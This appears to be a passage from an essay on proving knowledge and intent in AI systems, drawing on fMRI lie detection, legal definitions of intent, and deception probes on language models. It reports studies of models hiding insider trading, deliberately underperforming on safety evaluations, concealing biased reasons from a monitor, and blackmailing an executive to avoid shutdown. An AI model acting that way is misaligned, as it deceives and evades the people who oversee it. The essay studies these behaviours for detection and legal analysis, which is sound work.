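Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on scans from the deception task. They averaged each person's scans for truthful choices and for deceptive choices, and the classifier distinguished the two averages with 78.8 per cent accuracy in people whose scans were not used in training. They then applied it to the control task, where nobody could lie. It separated selfish from generous choices with 69.7 per cent accuracy, not significantly worse than its performance on lies. Much of its apparent success at detecting deception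 therefore came from something else, such as the pursuit of money or discomfort about breaking a social norm.

They also developed a correction, which they call dual-goal tuning. The classifier has a list of weights, b, one for each voxel. A second list, c, measures how strongly each voxel's signal goes with selfish choices in the control task. The correction is:

new weights = b − [(c · b) / (c · c)] c

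The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose there are just two voxels, b is (3, 1) and c is (1, 1). Then c · b is 4 and c · c is 2, so the correction subtracts 2 from each weight and leaves (1, −1). A signal that raises both voxels equally, as selfishness does in this example, no longer affects the score. The classifier can still use any difference between the voxels.

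After the correction, the classifier's output had almost no correlation with selfish choices in the control task. It still detected lies on single trials about as well as before (AUC 0.560, compared with 0.566). Unlike the uncorrected version, it could also distinguish deceptive choices from merely selfish ones, but only with an AUC of 0.533. These data therefore seem to contain a weak signal specific to deception. The occipital pole, at the back of the brain, lost all its predictive power, which suggests that its earlier success had nothing to do with deception.

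The single-trial scores matter most for a court because a criminal charge may depend on one statement or one decision, whereas the 78.8 per cent figure required averaging many choices of each kind. An AUC of 0.533 is barely better than guessing.

The suitcase team could use the same approach, and has already proposed comparing its game with a plain gamble. If a classifier trained to separate one suitcase from five also separated good bets from bad ones, it would probably be detecting expected value. The researchers could then use dual-goal tuning to remove that signal and see whether anything specific to knowledge remained. But the correction removes only the confounds that are present in the control task. Lee and colleagues' control game, for instance, could not rule out effects that arise only when a message can be true or false, such as the extra effort of composing a false one.

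### How far a 71 per cent result moves a belief

Suppose, generously, that a classifier is right 71 per cent of the time about knowing defendants and 71 per cent of the time about reckless ones, and that these rates hold for real crimes. Its result then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if she knew / chance of this result if she was reckless)

When the classifier's answer is "knowing", the factor is 0.71 / 0.29, or about 2.4. For a juror who thought the two states equally likely, this result raises the odds that the courier knew from 1 to 1 to 2.4 to 1, a 71 per cent belief. The law does not define proof beyond reasonable doubt as a percentage, but a juror who wanted to be 95 per cent sure would need odds of 19 to 1. If she started from even odds, she would need evidence with a factor of 19, such as a test that was right 95 per cent of the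 time about both states.

Her starting point makes a large difference:

| Belief that she knew, before the scan | After a "knowing" result | After a "reckless" result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 9% |
| 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 91% | 62% |
| 95% | 98% | 89% |

Four independent results of this quality would multiply the odds by about 36, which is more than enough. But four scans of the same woman are not independent if the classifier responds to her anxiety or to the money at stake, because the same confound would affect every scan. A factor of 2.4 is also optimistic. If the classifier is right only 55 per cent of the time, as it was in the comparison of one suitcase with two, the factor is about 1.2, and a belief of 50 per cent rises only to 55 per cent.

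### Weak evidence and the jury's task

Evidence with a factor of 2.4 has some value, and courts admit plenty of evidence that is no stronger. The law professor Frederick Schauer made this argument in *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010). Scientists require strong evidence before accepting a result, but a trial has to end in a verdict, and excluding weak evidence leaves jurors to rely on whatever remains. When they judge whether a witness is lying, much of what remains is her manner. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen report that people can tell a stranger's lies from truths only about 54 per cent of the time, and that police officers and lawyers do no better. If the error rate is the same for lies and truths, that accuracy gives a factor of just under 1.2.

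Schauer also argued that the standard should depend on who offers the evidence, because a prosecutor needs proof beyond reasonable doubt while a defendant only has to raise a doubt. In the table, a "reckless" result would take a juror from 95 to 89 per cent sure that the courier knew, which might be enough for some jurors to acquit her of knowing smuggling. A judge who excludes the scan because it might be wrong could therefore help to convict an innocent person.

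This is a strong reply to anyone who would exclude a test merely because scientists want better evidence, but it is a weaker defence of the tests that judges have actually seen. The 54 per cent figure comes from people judging whether strangers are lying, while jurors also have documents, other witnesses and cross-examination. More importantly, nobody knows the error rate of fMRI lie detection in real cases, so nobody can say that it beats 54 per cent. Jurors know from experience that a nervous witness may be honest, but they have no such experience with brain scans and might give a poor one far too much weight.

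Some judges have a different objection, which better science would not remove. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), a case about polygraphs, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a lie-detection expert can only give jurors another opinion, besides their own, about whether a witness is truthful. He worried that jurors might give up their duty to assess credibility. Stranch quoted this passage in *Semrau*. But only four of the nine justices supported that part of the opinion, and four others wrote that it went too far.

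Their doubt seems justified. The jury's role matters partly because jurors are supposed to reach accurate verdicts, so excluding a reliable test to protect that role would be hard to defend, especially if the test supported the defendant. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes Stranch's view that better technology might one day satisfy Rule 403.

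## What it means for an AI system to know or intend something

From dealing with people, jurors at Lorne Semrau's trial already had a working idea of what it means to intend fraud. The dispute over his brain scans was only about whether the scans could detect such intent. An expert who testifies that an AI system knew or intended something cannot rely on a shared idea like this, because nobody has settled what those words mean for a machine. Until someone does, there is no ground truth against which to check a reading of the system's state.

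The main example is an invented trading agent. In the first version, it owns 10,000 shares worth $50 each. It places very large buy orders that it is going to cancel, other traders mistake them for real demand, and the price rises to $51. The agent then sells its shares at the higher price. This scheme is known as spoofing. In the second version, the agent estimates that the shares are really worth $51 and buys 10,000 of them for a pension fund. Its buying also pushes the price from $50 to $51, but it would rather avoid this increase, whereas the spoofer profits from it.

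### Information that a system holds, uses or reports

The claim that the agent "knew" its orders would move the price could mean that researchers can recover this information from its activations, that the agent uses the information when it chooses its orders, or that it reports the information when asked.

Any of these can be true without the others. A model's activations may reveal how many words an email contains even if the number doesn't affect anything the model does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that interviews job applicants, lets race or gender affect its recommendations and justifies them on other grounds. That model would use information that it does not report. A trading agent might also recite a rule perfectly when asked but ignore it when trading.

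Legal knowledge is closest to use, but it does not require that the information change the particular act. A courier who knows about the drugs and does not care would have made the same trip without them. Her knowledge could still change what she does in other situations, such as leading her to switch queues if she saw a sniffer dog. If researchers alter the agent's representation of the price movement and it places the same orders, they have not shown that it was ignorant. To show that it was ignorant, they would have to test a range of situations in which the information ought to matter.

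Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss a requirement from the philosopher Harding, who wrote in 2023 about how models represent grammar. Besides carrying information and contributing to the model's task, a representation must be able to be wrong, just as a belief that the price will rise can be false.

### Four criteria for a belief

The Code defines knowledge of a circumstance as awareness that it exists, so a system without anything like beliefs could not know anything in this sense. Economists and philosophers often measure a person's beliefs by offering her bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of whether a claim is true, or how likely it is to be true. They give four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like.

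*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where true statements tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. A probe may be detecting one of these properties rather than truth. Some early probes that scored well failed when researchers added the word "not" to the sentences.

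*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If the agent strongly believes that the price will rise, it should strongly disbelieve that the price will not rise, and a change of wording should make no difference. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd, so the more strongly the agent believes one, the less it should believe the other. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could pass it.

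*Uniformity* requires one method of reading to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons, because a model that marked truth differently in every domain would be very hard to interpret. It may be the most important of the four in a legal case, because the dispute would concern what the agent believed about one share on one afternoon, and researchers would have to rely on a method they had developed on other facts.

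*Use* requires the model to draw on the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model advising someone who has to go out in the rain. The model can recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it picks the umbrella. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. The test is harder when nobody knows what the model is trying to achieve, because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems.

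A model can meet all four criteria to different degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may have nothing that meets them well. Since a verdict is all-or-nothing, a court would have to decide how well a model must meet them. But if the readings behaved like probabilities, they would fit the Code's scheme rather well. A reading of 95 per cent would point to knowledge, and one of 20 per cent to awareness of a risk. The suitcase experiment could make that comparison only through the number of suitcases.

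Belief is only one kind of attitude a system might have towards a claim. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a harder goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take a description of a system's algorithm, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list the system's current propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, desires and intentions. One entry for the spoofer might be "believes that the price will rise" and another "intends to cancel the orders". Chalmers also suggests logging the system's reasons and the internal mechanism behind each attitude.

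A log like this would be much more useful to a court than a probe that detects the topic of price rises, because hoping for a rise, fearing one and expecting one have different legal consequences. To list what a system knows, the logger would also need facts about the system's surroundings, because a system cannot know something that is false. The two couriers have identical brains, but only the one whose suitcase is full can know that it is. Chalmers acknowledges that building a thought logger would be hard, and points out that even for humans we have only piecemeal versions based largely on behaviour.

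### Intent defined from the law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law, mostly English. An agent directly intends a result under his definition if it meets four conditions when it acts:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
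4. It aims at the result, or it had another option that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

An agent can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from a great distance and expects to miss still intends to kill. Ashton adds that an agent that directly intends an end also directly intends whatever its action must bring about to reach that end. The spoofer cannot profit unless the price rises, so it directly intends the rise.

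An agent *obliquely* intends a side effect when it is almost certain that the effect will follow from its action, or from the action together with the result it is aiming at. The second possibility covers the man who bombs an airliner for the insurance, even if he doubts that his bomb will go off, because he is sure that the passengers will die if it does. Oblique intent roughly corresponds to knowledge in the Code. The pension fund's agent meets the definition if it is almost certain that buying 10,000 shares will raise the price.

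The second half of the fourth condition misclassifies the pension fund's agent. The agent could have bought nothing, which would have been less likely to raise the price, so under Ashton's wording it directly intends the rise, just as the spoofer does. By the same reasoning, the bomber directly intends the passengers' deaths, which Ashton classifies as a side effect. He defends the condition as a description of how courts infer a person's aim from what he chose to do when he had alternatives. That is a good reason to treat the choice as evidence of an aim, but not to make it part of the definition. Without that half of the condition, the definitions separate the two trading agents correctly.

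A prosecutor would have to investigate the plan to cancel as well as the price movement. Ashton describes spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades on them, in order to mislead the market. His definition of *ulterior* intent, which covers such plans, requires that the agent foresee a situation in which it would intentionally do the later act, and that it already be committed to doing it if that situation arises. He suggests that commitment may be easier to prove in software that has stopped learning, because its responses are fixed. But an honest trading program may also have a fixed response of cancelling its orders after bad news. Investigators would need to know whether the suspected spoofer was going to cancel in nearly every case, and whether it placed the orders because it was going to cancel them.

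### Intent as the reason for a choice

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

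The formal version compares the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative π′. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. Utility is a number for how good a result is by the agent's own standards. Considering sets allows for people who act for several reasons at once. Alice may give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, when no one of these would have been enough. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the condition about smaller sets excludes that from what she intends. A similar condition limits the circumstances in which the outcome counts as intended, so that an agent gets no credit for an outcome that would have happened by luck.

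For the trading agents, assume that the spoofer pays $200 in fees for its sham orders and that the other agent's buying raises the price by $1 for every 10,000 shares. The other agent then pays an average of $50.50 per share for 10,000 shares and $51 per share for 20,000.

| Agent's choice | Gain | Alternative | Gain from the alternative | The same, if the price moved as it did anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
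| Place sham orders, then sell | $9,800 | Sell without them | $0 | $10,000 |
| Buy 10,000 shares | $5,000 | Buy nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Buy 10,000 shares | $5,000 | Buy 20,000 shares | $0 | $10,000 |

The first two rows give the expected answers. The spoofer would skip the sham orders if the price were going to rise anyway, so it intends the rise. The other agent would still earn nothing by buying nothing, even if the price were going to rise anyway, so the rise is not its reason for buying. The third row gives the awkward result that this agent did intend the price movement. It stopped at 10,000 shares to avoid pushing the price higher, so the price was a reason for its choice, but only a reason to hold back. Ward and colleagues leave the set of alternatives open, and here the answer depends on which alternatives the investigator picks. An accusation that the agent drove the price up calls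 for a comparison with buying nothing.

Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent. Under their definition, Bob does not intend to destroy Alice's car, but he destroys it knowingly, and for many crimes knowledge is enough. Finding that an AI system did not intend some harm in their sense would therefore not rule out a culpable mental state.

Their definition also leads to a test that doesn't require seeing inside the agent. Experimenters arrange for the outcome to happen anyway and see whether the agent changes its behavior. Ward and colleagues apply this to software that plays CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the player, the software ignored it and kept going right, so it had not been trying to get the coin. They also gave GPT-4,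 a language model from 2023, the goal of making a user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

The test is equivalent to the definition only for an agent that always makes the best choice, however its circumstances change, and that changes its choice only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are not like this. The test has another limit in the trading example, because the pension fund's agent would also change its behaviour. It would buy more shares if the price were certain to move by the same amount whatever the agent did. Investigators would therefore have to look at how an agent's behaviour changed as well as whether it did.

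### Regulating AI without a guilty mind

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid most of these questions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so the law should apply objective standards to them. The law could require reasonable care, for instance, or presume that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies behind the system would be responsible.

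This has a practical advantage. If spoofing requires intent and software cannot have any, a firm could escape liability by replacing its traders with software, unless prosecutors could prove that someone at the firm had the required intent. But spoofing is wrong because of its purpose. Honest traders cancel orders all the time, so a purely objective rule would have to catch spoofers without punishing honest traders, perhaps by limiting how many orders a firm may cancel. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, evidence from inside the model would be useful mainly for judging the firm. If its engineers could have discovered that the agent was planning around the effect of its sham orders, they had a risk to fix, whether or not that planning is called intent.

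Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, also favours an objective standard. She cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for false information from its chatbot, because customers had reasonably believed it. Interpretability would add little to such a dispute, since the outcome depends on how a reasonable person would understand the chatbot's words.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, keep some of the vocabulary of mental states but use it to trace fault back to humans. They treat a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. A court would look for the goal in things like the reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. A reward for evading copyright protection would be strong evidence of what the developer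 wanted, but weaker evidence of what the system learned to pursue. The CoinRun software, for example, learned to go right although its designers wanted it to get the coin. Interpretability could help show when a system's goal differs from its developer's, and whether the system had predicted a harm that its developer claims nobody could foresee.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average score places a system in one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human supervision. They estimate that an imaginary contract-drafting assistant would score about 3.0, the second-highest level. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the test, and they worry that a system might simulate such behaviour during evaluation but not show it reliably in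 real use. Internal evidence could help detect this. But the score measures a general capacity, so it cannot show what a system intended on a particular trade. The spoofer and the pension fund's agent could be the same software on different days, with the same score.

### Seeing minds that are not there

In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes to use language and reported striking successes. One of the researchers, Herbert Terrace, later concluded that his chimpanzee Nim had mostly been imitating his trainers. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this episode with current research on AI "scheming", in which a system supposedly pursues its own goals in secret. They accuse researchers of repeating the old mistakes of attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and working without a clear theory.

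Some writers go further and deny that models have intentions at all. In *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe models as lacking intent or feeling, but they do so while cautioning that words like "learn" and "memorize" are technical terms in machine learning, and they do not argue that models lack intent. A common argument is that a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds at it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because that helped them do so. A model might likewise represent what is true because that helps it predict text.

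That reply doesn't answer Summerfield and colleagues' criticism, because it shows only that a model could have beliefs. A better answer is to use definitions that a system can fail to meet, with control conditions like the user who says "apple". Ward and colleagues do both, although their evidence about GPT-4 is a handful of conversations, which is not much better than anecdote. Their behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat turns off the boiler if someone warms the room with a fire, so by that test it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very wide range of systems and recommend it mainly for those that behave like rational agents. To show a stronger kind of intent than a thermostat's, a researcher would have to find a representation of the goal and show that the system uses it to plan.

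### A model in character

Tests for intent could mistake a character's plan for the model's own. For example, a novelist might ask a language model to write the first-person thoughts of Marsh, a crooked trader about to drive up a share price. A probe for manipulative plans might well detect one, because the model has to represent Marsh's plan to write about it. The behavioural test could also mislead. If the novelist adds that the price will rise anyway, Marsh's plan will change, and an investigator might conclude from that change that the model intended to raise the price.

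There is no real share, so at most the model intends to produce a story in which Marsh wants the price to rise. A thought log would have to keep Marsh's attitudes separate from the model's, and Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria offer one way to do this. If the model marks "the price will rise" as true only while it is writing as Marsh, and stops as soon as the novelist asks a factual question, the belief belongs to the character.

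If the same model were connected to a real brokerage account and told to trade as Marsh would, its orders would move a real price, and being in character would be a poor defence. Similarly, an actor who plays a pickpocket commits no crime on stage, but he does if he keeps a wallet taken from someone in the audience. GPT-4 was also following an assigned goal when it steered a real user towards "banana". The state in question belongs to the model together with its instructions, since the same model may pursue something else under different instructions.

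The harder case is a model that mistakes the real account for a simulation. It may intend to raise the price in what it takes to be a game, without being aware that anyone could lose money. It is then like a courier who believes the packets in her suitcase are stage props. Investigators would need to find out whether the model represented the market as real when it placed the orders. What it said as Marsh could not settle this, because Marsh would sound equally ruthless either way.

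### A stored fact that plays no part in the act

Language models store a vast number of facts in their adjustable connections, but only a few affect any one response. The freight-booking model might have learned in training that an old trade name refers to a banned chemical. A shipper's papers give only the trade name, and the model books the crate. When someone asks the next day what the name refers to, the model answers correctly.

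The model would meet Ashton's second condition, since it was capable of inferring what was in the crate. It would not meet his third, which depends on its estimate at the time, because it had not connected the name with the chemical. It also fails Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use for that booking. This seems right, because the courier asleep on the night train knows about her drugs only because she has already connected them with her suitcase. The model is more like a chemist who read the trade name in a textbook years ago and does not think of it when he signs for the crate. He may be negligent, but he does not know what the crate contains.

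Mukherjee and Chang would count a system's stored facts against its developer. In their view, a developer who trains a system on data about a known risk cannot then claim ignorance of it. But large models train on much of the public internet, which mentions almost every risk, so the rule, taken literally, would treat their developers as knowing about nearly all risks.

Ward and colleagues report a real exchange of this kind. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user made the same request and added that he already knew how to make C-4. The model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or it may have recognised the instructions the first time and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the explosive. It would have helped knowingly only in the second case. Researchers could not distinguish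 the two cases by asking the model afterwards, because the question would name the explosive. They might be able to do so with a recording of its activations during the first translation, if they could show that the model already represented the text as instructions for making an explosive.

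## Reading what a model knows from its activations

A recording of GPT-4's activations during the first translation would be a long list of numbers, and the usual way to interpret it is with a probe. Most published probes are designed to detect lying, not knowledge in the legal sense, but they are still relevant because a liar has to believe that what he says is false.

### How researchers build a deception probe

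Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common procedure, which they used on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google:

1. They took about 200 simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. They fed each statement to the model twice, as if the model had written it. Once they had told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once to pretend to be a deceptive one.
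3. They recorded the activations at one layer for every fragment of the statement except the last five, then averaged them.
4. They trained a linear classifier to tell from the average which instruction the model had received.
5. They tested the classifier on responses that the model had written itself, in quite different situations.

Leaving out the last five fragments prevents the classifier from succeeding by detecting falsehoods, because it receives "The blue whale is the" before it is clear whether the sentence will be true. Each recording can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The classifier's weights define a direction in that space, and the score measures how far the point lies along it. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Using the probe as an alarm also requires a threshold, for example one that only 2 per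 cent of honest responses exceed.

The model never tells a lie of its own during this training. The labels record which instruction it received, so the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive or just the instruction to play a deceiver.

The first probes of this kind were classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Burns and colleagues trained them in 2022, followed by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of their training statements. Natarajan and colleagues also cite Levy, who found that another early probe mainly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

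### High scores that do not travel

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used pairs of instructions to look for deceptive intent. Their probe reached an AUC above 0.96, according to Natarajan and colleagues, on tests where a model hid its insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, which is impressive for a probe trained on simple facts. But it also flagged some completely honest responses, and in a follow-up study, Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

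Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to cover more kinds of lying. Its six scenarios include models leaving out important facts and dodging questions with irrelevant truths. Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten datasets from these two projects. Several came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say elsewhere. The table gives the AUC for the standard probe and for the best of a set of probes trained on instructions about specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

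| Test | Standard probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying when explicitly told to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the right-hand column are biased upward because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, as they acknowledge. When they picked one probe in advance for all ten datasets, the average was 0.721. An investigator who does not yet know what kind of deception took place would also have to pick a probe in advance. The standard probe did no better than chance on deliberate underperformance, although much the same method had worked for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on a different and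 much larger model. Success with one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This could mean that models represent each kind of deception differently, or that each dataset contains some giveaway unrelated to deception.

The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation among 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent, but one would expect the same result if the probes detected the instructions themselves.

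*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) supports the second explanation. Kumar asked four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model factual questions and told them to answer either honestly or falsely. His probes separated the two conditions with an AUC of at least 0.998. Yet in 29 to 41 per cent of the cases where the model was told to answer falsely, it gave the correct answer anyway. On the largest model, the AUC was 1.000 for the real lies and 0.998 for these correct answers. Some may have been failed lies, where the model was wrong about the fact and gave the correct answer by accident, but this is unlikely to have happened in a third of cases. The probe was probably responding at least in part to the prompt, much as the suitcase classifier may have responded to the picture on the screen.

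When Kumar tested the same probe on answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs, its AUC on the largest model was 0.147. It rated honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones about 85 per cent of the time, so something that accompanied deception in the training data must have accompanied honesty in the test. Kumar attributes such failures to different kinds of deception occupying separate regions of the activation space, but that does not explain an AUC so far below 0.5, which is roughly what an unrelated direction should score.

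Some failures are easier to fix. Kumar's probe for the largest model fell to chance when the model answered in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate talk or Shakespearean English. After he added four styles to the training data, the average AUC on four other styles rose to 0.983. Adding training data in this way helps only with the kinds of variation that researchers think to include.

*Rift* (2026) reports much better generalisation. A probe built on Qwen models detected deception in two other model families, and one trained only on English lies identified lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly. If other laboratories confirm this, it would suggest that models have something in common when they lie. But translating a lie doesn't change the kind of deception, and Kumar's probes were also nearly perfect until the kind of deception changed.

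The newest of these evaluations, *AgentDecept* (2026), covers agents that use tools under pressure. Its probe for falsified information has an AUC of 0.979. But at a threshold that flags 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe catches only 56.8 per cent of the runs that contain falsification, and at one that flags 1 per cent, it catches 18.9 per cent. The false-alarm rate is per turn while the detection rate is per run, so an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one false alarm at the 2 per cent threshold if the errors were independent.

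A more basic problem for mens rea is that the researchers probed a different model from the one that acted. Google's Gemini produced the runs, but the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. They learned how GLM processes a record of Gemini's conduct, as if they had scanned a juror while she read the courier's text messages. This may help to find suspicious conduct, but it does not show what Gemini itself knew.

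### Who decides what counts as a lie?

All these scores depend on labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they need. To label a statement as a lie, they must already know what the model believed, which is what they wanted to use the probe to find out. The suitcase team had an easier task, because a person who sees a single suitcase will normally believe there is only one, whereas a model may treat the same information as a fact, a story or an instruction to play a part.

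One MASK prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was talking to the President. When they asked it who was likely to write MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

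In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company, and it then gave its name as Qwen. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim, whereas telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked with the MASK characters. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its answer was an honest mistake, even though it looks easy to label as a lie.

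Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsh wording without representing why. The summaries could be identical in both cases, but a person in the second position would discriminate without knowing it.

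A model's chain of thought sometimes makes its intent to deceive clear, as when the model writes that it is going to mislead the user. But if researchers take all their labels for a probe from such cases, they cannot tell whether it detects deception or only written plans to deceive. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model and then treat that belief as known. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to check whether the model acquired the belief, and they cite experiments in which it sometimes did not, especially when the facts were implausible.

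These problems are less severe for knowledge than for lying. Smith and colleagues think that questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes, provided that it has no reason to mislead anyone and its answers stay consistent when the questions are reworded. Researchers could therefore label what an agent knows about a file much more reliably than a suspected lie about it.

### Information that a model can put into words

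The Code requires awareness, but a probe can detect information that a person would not be aware of. When the courier lifts her case, her arm adjusts to the weight. Her nervous system has registered that the case is heavy, but she may not have noticed that it is heavier than the clothes she packed would make it. A perfect probe for weight would not distinguish her from a courier who had noticed the discrepancy.

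Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar distinction in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a given set of activations disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

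word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the set of activations at the chosen layer. J measures how much a small change in h alters the activations at the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts. U converts those final activations into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Averaging over many texts shows what the activations tend to make the model produce in general, rather than their effect in one passage.

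To test the lens, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens gave "soccer" a high score. When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with the rugby component, the answer changed to "rugby". They then built representations of many concepts by a separate method and split each into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

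The model also uses these representations to reason. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers eight, and the lens shows "spider" during the computation although the word is not in the question. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer became six. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

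The experiments most relevant to awareness compared reporting information with using it automatically. The researchers gave the model eight passages and changed its representation of each passage's language, for example from Spanish to French. When asked what language a Spanish passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. In another test, with eleven passages, the model kept its lines to the right width, but the number of characters appeared in the lens only when a question required it.

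This is closer to the legal idea of awareness than an ordinary probe result. If "stolen" appeared in the lens as an agent prepared to send a file, and altering it changed both what the agent said about the file and how it handled it, that would be good evidence that the information was not merely stored or processed automatically. But the word alone would not show the agent's attitude, because an agent might represent "stolen" when it is sure the file is stolen, suspects that it is, or has just ruled that out.

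Not finding the word would prove less than finding it. The courier asleep on the night train still knows about her drugs, and a model might similarly have connected a file with a theft several steps earlier without currently representing that connection in a readable form. The lens also works best for concepts that correspond to a single fragment of text. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on labelling, reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In a commentary invited by Anthropic and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he expects the lens to produce many false positives and miss some important things, and he sees it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

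Even so, the lens could help with the labelling problem. When Claude played a character, "fictional" or "disclaimer" often scored highly at the start of its turn, but neither did when it answered as itself. In a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while Claude was still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed about 30 related word directions, the share of runs where Claude wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Claude's recognition that the scenario was artificial had therefore affected what it did. An investigator could start with the same kind of test to find out whether a trading agent took the market for a simulation.

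### Decoding how sure a model is

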